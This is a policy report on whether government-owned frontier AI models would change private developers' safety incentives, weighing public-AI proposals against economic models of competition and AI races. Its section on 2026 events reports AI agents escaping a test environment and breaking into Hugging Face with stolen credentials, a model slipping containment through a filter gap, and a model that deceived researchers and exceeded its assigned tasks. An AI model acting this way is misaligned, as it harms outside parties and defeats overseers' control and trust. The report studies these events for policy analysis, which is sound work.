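# Whether publicly owned frontier AI models would improve safety incentives

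## The claim, and the forms public ownership could take

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Private companies, chiefly the American firms OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the leading ones and decide largely for themselves how long to test a model, when to release it and how much to disclose about it. Since 2023 a number of academics, foundations and legislators have proposed that governments also build or own such models, an idea usually called public AI. Its supporters give many reasons, from cheaper access to independence from a handful of suppliers. Some also argue that it would improve safety, because a public developer would push private developers to take more care and to be more open about what they do.

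That claim is narrower than the overall case for public AI, and it can be wrong even if the rest of the case is right. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) recounts, for example, that Sweden's GPT-SW3 began as a response to ChatGPT's poor performance in Swedish. Such a model can serve its users well without changing any American laboratory's testing schedule. The safety claim holds only if public ownership changes safety incentives, meaning the gains and losses that give a developer reason to spend money or time on preventing harm.

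### Who makes the claim

*An Alternative to Regulation*, an early paper on the idea by the academics Vincent, Bau and two colleagues (2023), defined public AI as publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. It recommended public AI as both an alternative and a complement to regulation. *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2024), proposed a public option, a publicly provided service offered alongside private ones that people are free to use or ignore. This service would set a baseline of price, quality and ethical practice that companies would have to match.

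The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, published the most explicit safety argument in September 2024. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal propose that the United States government own data centres and models and regulate the private industry like a public utility. Two longer white papers describe the design in more detail. The Public AI Network, a coalition of advocates, published one in 2024, and Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues wrote the other, *Public AI* (2025), for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. The literature is small and its contributors know each other. Vincent and Joshua Tan wrote two of the papers together and belong to the Public AI Network, and *Policy 101*, a Harvard primer by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, copies its definition word for word from Vanderbilt. Agreement among these texts is therefore weaker evidence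 than their number suggests.

In its strongest form, the combined argument is that safety benefits everyone, so a firm that pays for it gets only part of the return, while its rivals gain from any delay. Rules alone will not fix this, because regulators know less than the firms and the technology changes faster than the rules. A government that builds its own frontier model has no shareholders to satisfy, learns how the technology works, and shows the public what careful development looks like. Private firms must then match that model or lose customers, staff and political goodwill.

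### Why private developers may spend too little on safety

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. Suppose another month of testing costs a developer $10 million and prevents an average of $50 million in harm, of which the developer would have borne $5 million through lawsuits and lost business. Society gains from the test, but the developer loses $5 million by running it and so has a financial reason to skip it. The same problem arises whenever a test costs more than it saves the developer but less than it saves society as a whole.

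Sitaraman and Pascal write that the private sector "dramatically under-invests" in AI safety. The only evidence they cite is an April 2024 news article about a study that found little research on the topic. The amount of research in a field is a poor guide to what a company spends on testing its own product, so the claim depends more on the economic logic than on measurement.

Competition on speed makes the problem worse. A month's delay costs a monopolist a month of revenue, but a firm with close rivals may also lose customers for good. Sieker and colleagues describe corporations racing to build ever more capable models and investing billions with little regard for societal benefit or safety.

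Buyers also cannot see some harms. A customer can judge a model's price and the quality of its answers within an afternoon, but has no practical way to find out how often the model would deceive its operator or what it would do with a stolen password. A developer that spends heavily on preventing such behavior can hardly charge for that work. The Public AI Network predicts that safety work will be among the first things AI firms cut when they have to save money, and points to technology companies that had already laid off their AI ethics teams.

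Liability and reputation push in the opposite direction. The effect of liability is uncertain, and Vincent and colleagues noted in 2023 that the law had yet to settle how it applies to some uses of generative AI. On reputation, Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who works in the AI infrastructure business, argues that a company's share price generally falls when it does something bad for society, and that this is also accountability. He makes the argument in *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024), an annotated rebuttal of the Vanderbilt paper. This pressure can work only for harms that become known.

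The third pressure comes from staff. Dario Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic after reported disagreements about safety, and Ilya Sutskever, another former OpenAI executive, founded Safe Superintelligence. Sitaraman and Pascal cite both departures as a sign that firms neglect safety. Lockwood takes the same example to show that private people with private money dealt with the problem without a government telling them to. Neither reading accounts for Anthropic becoming one of the leading developers, which meant that a departure intended to put safety first also added a strong competitor to the race.

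### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Events in the second half of 2026 show both sets of pressures at work, and a publicly owned rival can't explain them because there was none at the frontier. In July OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The damage fell on a company that neither sold nor used those agents, so it was a clear externality.

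OpenAI responded in August by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and it put its largest training run on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company also introduced a monitoring system that adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and promised not to bill customers for it. Anthropic, its main rival, did not follow, and said its own guardrails already prevented the behaviour that might call for such a pause, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Neither company was stopping, although the frontier companies did sign a joint letter on "pacing".

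In a second incident, on 20 September, an internal research model found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a machine can look up, and escaped a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the escape to a new pause in training OpenAI's most powerful models. OpenAI has since explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* how it contains models during research, tests them before staff use them and monitors them after release.

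While that pause was in force, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, discusses the decision alongside the firm's "breakneck speed". OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two further models, Sol and Luna, the week before.

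On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni believes the company dismissed the three for putting safety above its near-term interests. Chan reports both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), and an outsider cannot tell which is right. The researchers feared that the affair would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly. If it does, staff will put less pressure on the company from within, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

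These months serve as a baseline for the claim about public ownership. A private developer gave up time, computing power and a finished model without any public competitor. The pauses came after accidents, the first of which had an outside victim, so they may show only fear of bad publicity. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence for the restraining pressures, because the company found the faults in its own tests before any customer encountered them. Evidence that a public model makes private firms safer would have to show an effect beyond what these firms already do.

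### Five mechanisms

The proposals conflate several ways a public model might change private developers' behaviour. These need to be considered separately because each rests on different assumptions and can fail even if the others hold.

The simplest mechanism is exit. If a good public model exists, customers who distrust a private developer can leave, and the developer has to win them back. Schneier and Sanders argue for this directly, and the Public AI Network expects a public option to set a dependable floor for price and quality. Sitaraman and Pascal apply the same idea to the government as a customer. They argue that even a model reserved for official use would discipline contractors, since an agency could do the work in-house, but the benefits they expect are lower prices and punctual delivery. None of these writers shows that customers would leave over *safety*, though all of them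 assume it.

Download figures suggest, however, that openness by itself draws few people away from a well-funded commercial product. Tan and colleagues report that in late May 2025 Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, had 900,000, and OLMo 2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, had 29,000. Meta's model is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. The other two are fully open, so their training data, code and method are also available. Users choose models for many reasons, and these figures do not isolate any one of them.

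A public model could also serve as a visible standard. In what economists call yardstick competition, an overseer judges one supplier by the results of a comparable one, which exposes poor performance. The Public AI Network argues that public builders would develop high standards for safe design, which others could adopt or governments could make compulsory. Vincent and colleagues similarly expect "exemplar systems" to speed up standardisation. Any improvement can be credited to the public model if private firms adopt its standards voluntarily, but if a law compels them, most of the credit belongs to regulation, and the model has at most shown that the rule is practicable. Both routes assume that the public developer is in fact safer, and that its model is close enough in capability for the comparison to reflect badly on private firms.

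The best-argued way public ownership could improve safety incentives is by giving the state technical knowledge. Regulators who have never trained a large model depend on the firms to understand what is feasible, what it costs and what can go wrong. Vincent and colleagues write that there is "no replacement for actually building AI". Sitaraman and Pascal similarly argue that officials with technical experience could judge what vendors offer in procurement, and that safety research requires models that public employees and independent scientists can build and take apart themselves. But this knowledge changes private incentives only if someone uses it to write and enforce rules. A state might also acquire much of it more cheaply by testing other developers' models, as the UK's AI Security Institute does.

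Public ownership would also give staff and researchers another employer. The Public AI Network hopes for a "virtuous revolving door" through which people trained in public institutions spread their expertise and habits to regulators, the civil service and private firms. Another employer would also give safety researchers more bargaining power, because they could disagree with management knowing they had an equally interesting public job to go to, and management would worry more about losing them. After the dismissals at OpenAI, this benefit looks more important than spreading expertise, but the proposals barely mention it. It would arise only if the public jobs were comparable in pay and in access to powerful models.

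Finally, a developer without shareholders has less reason to hurry. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that corporate incentives push towards release without enough testing, whereas public developers answer to Congress, the press and political appointees. If dangerous capabilities appear, they would rather have public employees encounter them first, in a closed and classified facility. The weakness of this argument is that it assumes governments are patient. Sitaraman and Pascal also want the United States to stay at the cutting edge in its competition with China, call for a "sprint" to build public AI, and cite as precedents the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, both of which were races. Sieker and colleagues warn that states have begun to treat AI as a zero-sum game. The absence of shareholders also directly affects only the public developer, and can influence private rivals only through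 one of the other four mechanisms.

### What a government might own

In this report, a publicly owned model is one that a government or public body owns and governs, whether it built the model, bought it or took it over. Pythia and OLMo are open, but they fall outside this definition because they come from private organisations. Public ownership can take at least five forms, which do not all trigger the same mechanisms.

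| Form | What the public body owns | Mechanisms it could set off |
|---|---|---|
| Public option | A model and the service that delivers it to ordinary users | All five |
| Public research laboratory | A model for scientists and officials, with few outside customers | Standard, knowledge, staff, less hurry |
| Shares in private firms | Part of a company | Some knowledge; less hurry if the state uses its votes that way |
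| Full nationalisation | One company or the whole industry | Knowledge and less hurry; no exit or comparison once private rivals are gone |
| Public computing power | Data centres and chips, but no model | Knowledge and staff, in part |

Most of the proposals are for the public option, although Vincent and colleagues also allow for a national AI agency similar to a health service, or library-like bodies that help people use a variety of models. In 2024 the Public AI Network found several public models but no public utility that covered everything from computing to the finished product. The research laboratory is usually compared to CERN, the European particle physics centre, which sells nothing to consumers.

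Fewer people have advocated nationalisation. Charles Jennings did so in *Politico* in August 2023, arguing that it was the only way to control AI. Nationalisation is hard to reconcile with the safety claim, since a state that owns the whole industry has no private rivals left to improve. A state that holds shares gains influence over a company but also a stake in its profits, and a treasury that relies on dividends may press for quick returns as much as any investor. American politicians revived both ideas in 2026.

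Governments have found public computing power the easiest form to start. Sitaraman and Pascal regard the existing American efforts as half-measures. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing and data, relies on the dominant AI firms for much of what it provides. The Department of Energy's FASST initiative, for which the president's budget requested $455 million, also seemed likely to rely on private infrastructure. Such programmes may support valuable safety research, but they do not produce a model that competes with those of the dominant firms.

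Real projects often fall between these forms. Sieker and colleagues therefore propose a "gradient of publicness" with six levels, running from commercial firms that share useful components, through publicly funded supercomputers and datasets, to systems whose data, model and computing are all public. They place Spain's Alia at the top and OLMo one level lower, because OLMo depends on commercial computing. The scale measures openness, purpose and control but not safety, so a model could reach the top level without anyone having tested it for dangerous behaviour.

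### Lockwood's objections and the proponents' own warning

Lockwood writes somewhat heatedly, disclaims expertise in both AI and policy, and earns his living in the industry he defends. But he has worked on government supercomputing as a contractor, and his central objection comes from that experience. The Vanderbilt paper predicts that "more affordable mission-driven staff" would build public AI. Lockwood thinks no such people exist in this field. He argues that to compete with industry, a government would have to pay its AI researchers more than the president earns, and then offer them a slow, consensus-driven workplace. If he is right, the staff mechanism would work in reverse, with the public laboratory training people for private firms.

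From this he concludes that a government cannot match the frontier companies and should not try. He calls duplicating their training runs "not tractable, full stop" and instead recommends partnership, like the long collaboration between the Department of Energy's laboratories and computer manufacturers. He also asks what happens to a public data centre when Congress fails to pass a budget and the machines stand idle. Sitaraman and Pascal had promised that public AI would complement private investment and not crowd it out. Lockwood agrees that there is no danger of crowding out, but his reason is that a public model would be too weak to displace anyone.

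Two of Lockwood's points bear directly on safety. Sitaraman and Pascal trust the government with dangerous AI because of its record with nuclear weapons, disease samples and state secrets. Lockwood replies that private firms may not compete in those fields, which would leave no private record to compare with the government's. That is a fair warning about historical analogies. His second point, that the companies guard their training facilities at least as well as governments guard classified data centres, is weaker. He was referring to theft by hostile states, but the escapes of 2026 showed that OpenAI, at least, had not secured its systems against its own models.

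Tan and colleagues respond to the objection that public projects are inefficient and prone to capture, meaning control by interests they should be independent of, whether the industry or the politicians in office. They concede the risk but point to successes such as GPS, the internet, the Hubble telescope and CERN. These show that public bodies can build remarkable things, but Hubble and CERN never had to keep pace with private firms that sold the same service and released a new version every few weeks.

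Proponents themselves raise the hardest objection. Vincent and colleagues warn that a public model may not matter at all unless it is good, or at least matches the private ones. They add that a weaker model could still build expertise in government, support science and help develop standards. A capability lag, the time by which a public model trails the best private ones, therefore hurts some mechanisms more than others. It weakens exit most, since few customers will accept a much worse product for the sake of its governance. It also weakens comparison, because a firm can always say that its more powerful model raises problems that have not arisen with the public one. Knowledge suffers less, though an agency that has built only older models may misjudge the dangers of the newest ones.

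The lag also puts two parts of the claim in tension, because it is not obvious that a public developer can take its time and still stay near the frontier while private firms hurry. Sieker and colleagues try to reduce this conflict. They want at least one fully open "capstone model" with capabilities approaching those of the best proprietary models, without turning public policy into a contest with the commercial laboratories. But openness creates a safety problem, since nobody can recall a capable model once the public can download it. Vincent and colleagues accept that transparency and safety can be in direct tension and suggest public auditing or graded disclosure, while Sitaraman and Pascal set aside the dispute over open and closed models. Safety and openness may therefore require different public models.

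### Three questions for every case

Few publicly owned AI models exist, and none has a long history, so much of the evidence has to come from older industries where public and private bodies operated side by side or one after the other. Three questions make such different cases comparable.

It matters whether private rivals changed their behaviour after the public body arrived. Changes in price or programme content are worth recording, but they are poor evidence for a claim about safety and openness. A firm that did improve after the public body arrived may have been reacting to an accident, a lawsuit or a new law instead, as OpenAI reacted to the break-in at Hugging Face.

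A public body can set a visible standard only if it is itself safe and open. A government that both runs and polices a dangerous activity may excuse failures in its own laboratory that it would punish in a private one.

The side effects to look for are crowding out, capture by industry or politicians, a growing capability lag, and a public developer that speeds up the race it was supposed to slow.

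## What economic theory predicts when a public developer enters

Economists have modelled competition between public and private firms since the 1960s, usually with electricity, hospitals or prisons in mind. Their results each bear on one of the mechanisms by which public ownership is supposed to improve safety, and several are less encouraging than supporters of public AI might expect. More recent models cover races between AI developers, and in these an additional competitor can make outcomes worse even if it has good intentions.

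### Yardstick competition

A regulator who bases a monopoly's price on that monopoly's own costs gives it little reason to cut them, since every cut lowers the price. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed tying the price to the costs of identical firms instead. Suppose two identical water companies each have costs of 100, and the regulator pays each one whatever the other spends. A company that cuts its costs to 90 still receives 100 and keeps the difference, so both have a reason to cut costs as far as society would want. Shleifer extended the scheme to firms that differ in ways a regulator can observe. He compared it to how Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, pays hospitals by the patient's diagnosis group.

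The scheme needs comparable suppliers, a measurable result, and someone who rewards or punishes suppliers for it. Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. A public model that lagged in capability would be hard to compare with the leading private models. Unlike costs, the probability that a model will deceive its operator does not appear in a company's accounts. A developer that does badly in a comparison loses nothing unless customers, courts or a regulator act on the result.

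Shleifer's mechanism rewards low costs, so a government that compared AI developers on price or speed of release would penalise whichever spent most on safety. It would have to compare them on safety itself, or on a reasonable proxy such as the number of dangerous behaviours that outside testers find.

The theory does not require any of the suppliers to be public. A regulator could compare the several private developers already at the frontier with one another. A public developer would be a useful yardstick if all the private firms skimped on safety to the same degree, because comparing them with one another would not reveal it. American advocates of public electricity wanted the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power supplier founded in 1933, to serve as a similar yardstick for private utilities.

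### Customers as judges

Without a regulator, only customers can punish a developer for neglecting safety. As an illustration, a developer earns 100 a year and could spend 10 of it on safety, leaving 90. If it does not spend, and buyers have an equally capable public model that they know to be safer, 20 per cent of them leave and the developer keeps 80, so spending is more profitable. But if the public model is less capable and only 3 per cent would leave, the developer keeps 97 by not spending and has no financial reason to spend. The two choices are equally profitable when 10 per cent would leave, because the lost revenue then equals the cost of safety.

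Only the additional departures that the public model causes count in its favour. If 12 per cent of buyers would have switched to a careful private rival anyway, the developer would have spent the 10 without the public model.

Now suppose buyers cannot observe safety. The developer keeps all 100 if it skimps, however good the public model is. If an outside tester might expose it, its expected loss is the chance of exposure multiplied by the revenue it would then lose. If 20 per cent of buyers would switch, safety pays only when the chance of exposure is above one half. If only 3 per cent would switch, safety does not pay even when exposure is certain. In this example, outside testing and a good public alternative each make the other more effective.

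Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argue in *The Proper Scope of Government* that private firms have exactly the incentives society wants, without any public supplier, if customers can judge quality for themselves and suppliers compete at every level of quality. Each shortfall then loses a firm revenue, and each improvement earns it more. They think this is plausible for schools but not for hospitals, because patients often cannot tell whether a hospital has withheld care to save money. Customers' ability to leave therefore plays only a narrow role in the case for public AI. Competition between private firms might be enough if buyers can judge safety, and a public rival will not make buyers leave if they cannot.

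A cheap public model could even reduce a private developer's spending on safety by crowding out the revenue that makes it worthwhile. Suppose the developer earns 100 in revenue and spends 10 on safety testing. A subsidised public model then takes 60 of that revenue on price alone, and a fifth of the remaining 40 depends on the developer being safe. Testing still costs about 10, because the cost barely changes with the number of users, but the developer now stands to lose only 8 by skimping, so it stops testing.

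### A public firm among private rivals

A mixed oligopoly is a market with a few large suppliers, at least one public and at least one private. Poyago-Theotoky (2024), in *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises*, traces the field to a 1966 article by Merrill and Schneider, who presented the public firm as a middle course between complete state ownership and regulated private ownership. In the standard model, private firms maximise profit, while the public firm maximises social welfare, meaning consumers' gains plus all firms' profits. Private firms with market power produce too little and charge too much. A public firm can correct this by producing more, which lowers the price.

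*Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly* (De Fraja and Delbono, 1989) shows that a public firm can leave society worse off by expanding until its last unit costs as much as buyers will pay for it. In the model, one public firm and *n* private firms sell an identical product at a price of *a* − *Q*, where *Q* is total output. A firm that makes *q* units has costs of *f* + *kq*²/2, so each unit costs more than the last. The private firms stop expanding earlier to keep the price up, so the public firm makes units that its rivals could have made more cheaply. This waste matters more as the number of private firms rises.

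A numerical example with *a* = 100, *k* = 1 and no fixed costs shows how large the effect is. It compares a public firm that pursues welfare with the same firm pursuing profit, as the other firms do.

| Private rivals | Welfare if the public firm pursues welfare | Welfare if it pursues profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,200 | 3,125 |
| 2 | 3,611 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 3,878 | 3,889 |

With three rivals, the welfare-seeking firm makes 28.6 units and each private firm makes 14.3. The public firm's last unit costs twice as much to make as a private firm's. If all four pursued profit, each would make 16.7 units and buyers would pay more, but total welfare would be higher. The difference is only about 0.3 per cent, however, and Poyago-Theotoky notes that the case for keeping the firm public is clear if it can set its output before its rivals set theirs.

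This model leaves out harm to outsiders, so its result does not carry over directly to safety. Its changes in output are more relevant. With three private rivals, the welfare-seeking public firm reduces each rival's sales by about 14 per cent but raises total output from 66.7 to 71.4. If every use of an AI model carried the same risk to outsiders, total risk would be higher than if all four firms sought profit. To avoid increasing total risk, the public firm has to be safer than the rivals it displaces by enough to offset the additional use.

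Models of pollution give more hopeful results. Poyago-Theotoky reports that even one public firm that counts environmental damage among its own losses can improve matters, and under some conditions can bring about the best possible outcome. Much of that work pairs the public firm with a tax on emissions, which a government can levy because it can measure them. In a 1994 model by Grilo, one public and one private firm together supply the right quality of product, but the model assumes that every buyer can see quality and prefers more of it, and neither assumption holds for the safety of a frontier model.

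A public firm may also compete unfairly. *Incentives for Anticompetitive Behavior by Public Enterprises* argues that public enterprises can have stronger reasons than profit-seeking firms to disadvantage competitors and evade rules meant to protect competition. An enterprise that values size over profit can sell below cost for years. If this drives private firms out, the market as a whole might become safer or more dangerous.

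### Safety that no contract can specify

Theories of mixed oligopoly mostly assume that the public firm pursues social welfare, and therefore that it is careful. Hart and colleagues start instead from what the person in charge stands to gain.

The main example is a prison whose manager can put effort into cutting costs, which lowers quality, or into raising quality. The government cannot write either kind of effort into a contract, because nobody can list in advance every situation that might arise. A contractor who owns the prison and saves 10 by hiring cheaper guards keeps all 10, even if the loss in quality is worth 8. A public manager needs the government's permission for the change, so the two bargain over the net gain of 2 and the manager gets at most 1. A contractor who finds a quality improvement worth 10 has to persuade the government to pay for it and ends up with half. A public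 manager who finds the same improvement gets at most half, and less if the government can keep the idea and replace the manager.

In the paper's notation, slightly simplified, *c*′ is the saving from a little more effort to cut costs, *b*′ is the resulting loss of quality, and *β*′ is the gain from a little more effort to improve quality. The parameter *λ* is 1 if the public manager is irreplaceable and lower otherwise. Each manager adds effort until the personal gain from another unit equals its cost, which is 1.

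| | Effort on cutting costs stops when | Effort on improving quality stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | *c*′ − *b*′ = 1 | *β*′ = 1 |
| Private owner | *c*′ = 1 | *β*′/2 = 1 |
| Public manager | *λ*(*c*′ − *b*′)/2 = 1 | *λβ*′/2 = 1 |

The private owner ignores the harm that cost-cutting does to quality and so cuts too much. The private owner and the public manager both put too little effort into improving quality, and a public manager who can be replaced puts in the least. Private ownership is therefore always cheaper, but quality may be better or worse. Public ownership is preferable if cost-cutting does serious damage and either quality improvements matter little or public employees are at least as motivated to make them as private ones.

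The evidence from actual prisons was limited. Hart and colleagues cite a Tennessee evaluation in which a privately managed prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over fifteen months, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons. The state's report gave this difference little weight because the prisons may have recorded injuries differently.

AI safety rules are incomplete in the same way. A law or purchasing contract can require a named test, but it can hardly specify how hard staff should look for a failure nobody has yet imagined. A private owner who gains from an early release has a reason to cut back on that search. The harm may also be greater than the prison model allows, since Hart and colleagues assume that a cost cut never does more harm than it saves. Skipping the $10 million test in the earlier example breaks that assumption. A government that owned the developer and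 took the harm into account would run the test.

But improvements also matter a great deal in AI safety, because existing methods are immature. Public managers have a weaker incentive to make them, because their gains from a new idea depend on what the government lets them keep. The theory is therefore inconclusive about frontier AI. My best reading is that a public laboratory would reliably run its existing tests but be slow to invent better ones.

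Hart and colleagues apply the same reasoning to defence. They favour private production of weapons because a buyer can specify how a weapon should perform and innovation is important. They would keep the armed forces public, partly because a government can dismiss a general it distrusts but might have to wait for a private army to breach its contract before dismissing it. A frontier model resembles both weapons and armed forces, because buyers can test its performance but nobody can list in advance everything it must not do.

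*Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* offers another explanation for public managers' weak incentives, which is that they have soft budgets, meaning they expect the government to cover a shortfall. Soft budgets can both help and harm safety, because a laboratory that expects a rescue has less financial reason to skip a test but also less reason to find a cheaper one.

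All of this concerns two possible owners of the same prison, so it helps predict whether a public developer would be careful, but not how private developers would respond.

### The race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

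A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind which team wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety level *s* depends on its lead Δ over the next team. To catch up, the second team would have to choose a safety level of *s* − Δ, which would also be its expected gain from winning. If it lets the leader win, its expected gain is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is how much less it values a rival's safe win than its own. The two gains are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to catch up.

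When enmity is 1, the leader's level of safety equals its lead, and the second team could tie only by abandoning safety entirely. The cases below assume an enmity of 1 for simplicity.

| Projects in the race | Leader's lead | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Private developers at 1.0 and 0.7 | 0.3 | 70% |
| The same two, plus a public entrant racing from 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| The same two, plus a public entrant that always chooses full safety | 0.3 | 70% |
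| The two leaders merge at 1.0, with the next rival at 0.4 | 0.6 | 40% |

The racing entrant increases the risk even if it doesn't win, because it forces the leader to give up precautions. Taking the lead may not reduce the risk either. A public project with a capability of 1.2 would be only 0.2 ahead of the best private one, and if it raced like the others, the risk would be 80 per cent. It would need a capability above 1.3 to make the race safer than it was before it entered. The entrant that always chooses full safety scores −0.1 with a capability of 0.9, so the other developers don't have to respond to it. To be sure of winning with full safety, it would need a capability of about 2.0, twice that of the private leader.

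If enmity falls to 0.5, the original pair face a 40 per cent risk and the racing entrant raises it to 80 per cent, while the merged project can take full precautions. The simplification no longer holds at that level, because the second team would not abandon all precautions to catch up. A public developer might reduce enmity if private firms minded its success less than another private firm's. Armstrong and colleagues do not explore this possibility because they assume that every team feels the same enmity towards every other.

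The number of teams affects the risk even if nobody knows in advance who will lead. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, which measures how much skill counts compared with taking risks. With *µ* and enmity both at 1, and capabilities public, the average risk is 67 per cent with two teams, 75 per cent with three and 83 per cent with five. The two-team risk falls to 50 per cent if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, and to about 42 per cent if capabilities stay public but skill counts for twice as much.

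These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did their damage during an evaluation. If every developer can cause a disaster independently, even a careful entrant adds some risk.

A little experimental evidence supports the idea that position in the race affects safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position and the opponent's behaviour. This would be a problem if a public developer overtook a private one, or if it was itself behind and under pressure to catch up. However, the finding came from exploratory analyses of a short, stylised race in which players' choices put only themselves at risk.

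### When safety need not cost speed

In their model, Armstrong and colleagues subtract a team's safety level from its capability, so every precaution slows the team down. In practice, some precautions do slow development, such as another month of testing before release, but others mainly require money or computing power, such as the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that puts 50 per cent of its computing power into making models more capable, 5 per cent into safety research and 45 per cent into serving customers. Moving computing power from customers to safety research does not delay new capabilities in the model. In Gan's scenario, making this shift early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, while customers receive 11.5 per cent less service over the period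 than they otherwise would. Gan takes the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and it is not an estimate of the actual danger.

A private firm would be reluctant to give up that much service voluntarily, since customers pay for its computing power. A publicly funded developer could do so more easily, but it would then have fewer satisfied customers, which would make it a weaker alternative to the private models.

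*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) treats the cost of safety as variable. In its model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A parameter *θ* measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. A high *θ* means a large "safety tax", the additional cost of a safe system over an equally capable unsafe one. This tax can be low or even negative where only safe products sell, and the paper gives self-driving cars as an example.

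The effect of cheaper computing power on safety depends on *θ*. If safety and performance both grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, a lower price for everyone makes identical developers safer when *θ* is below 1 and less safe when it is above 1. Public data centres that serve all developers could therefore improve or reduce safety, depending on the value of *θ*, which nobody has measured well.

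Unless *θ* is low, a small subsidy to a single developer reduces overall safety, because the developer uses much of it to compete. A very large subsidy can make a safe outcome almost certain, because the other developers are then practically unable to compete and the subsidised one can concentrate on safety. Safety improves in that case because private rivals no longer matter, not because they have become more careful, as supporters of public AI promise they will.

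Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the more careful developer usually improves safety if that developer is much more concerned about safety than its competitors and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If it is only somewhat more careful, the subsidy often makes safety worse, because rivals may cut corners to keep up and the careful developer may not be able to make up for that. A modestly funded public laboratory that is a little more cautious than the industry would fall into the second case.

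Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer at selected values but did not prove them in general. Their model also assumes that developers value safety only because a disaster would make them lose the prize or impose other losses. The paper notes that a developer who cared purely about safety would behave differently. Some public laboratories might be closer to this than any private firm.

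### Research races and openness

An older result is more favorable to public entry. In a patent race, the winner takes the whole reward, so private firms trying to beat each other spend more on research than is best for society. According to Poyago-Theotoky, Delbono and Denicolò showed in 1993 that replacing one of the private competitors with a public firm can reduce both firms' research spending and raise welfare. The public firm values the discovery no matter who makes it, so it has less reason to spend money just to be first.

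This result depends on patents strong enough to prevent imitation. If rivals can copy a discovery, firms tend to do too little research, and a public firm helps by doing more. AI developers can keep some of their methods secret, but competitors often reproduce a new capability within months. It is therefore unclear whether a public laboratory should slow research or add to it. The answer may differ between capability research, where firms race, and safety research, where they can wait for others to fund it. The race to sequence the human genome is the closest historical test.

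*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much such a race might raise the risk of catastrophe. In its illustrative scenario, three competing laboratories get through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. A common rule on research would extend that stage to 69 months and lower the probability to 4.1 per cent. Each laboratory races harder when there are more of them. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the benefit is much smaller than under a common rule. This is still better than in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a safety-first entrant that cannot win has no effect.

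In Gan's model, if every laboratory immediately published its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. But a public laboratory can publish only its own findings. Its rivals could use them while keeping their own secret, and by helping weaker firms catch up, the public laboratory could narrow the lead that gives the strongest firm room to be careful. Gan adds that real releases are late and incomplete, and also reach foreign competitors.

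Theorists disagree about whether developers should know how capable their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues find that such knowledge increases the danger, but in their model teams choose a level of safety once and cannot respond later. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Each can hold back as long as the other does, and respond if it sees its rival pulling ahead. Hidden progress makes this restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. A government with the expertise to inspect private laboratories could help by detecting hidden progress, whether or not it owned a model.

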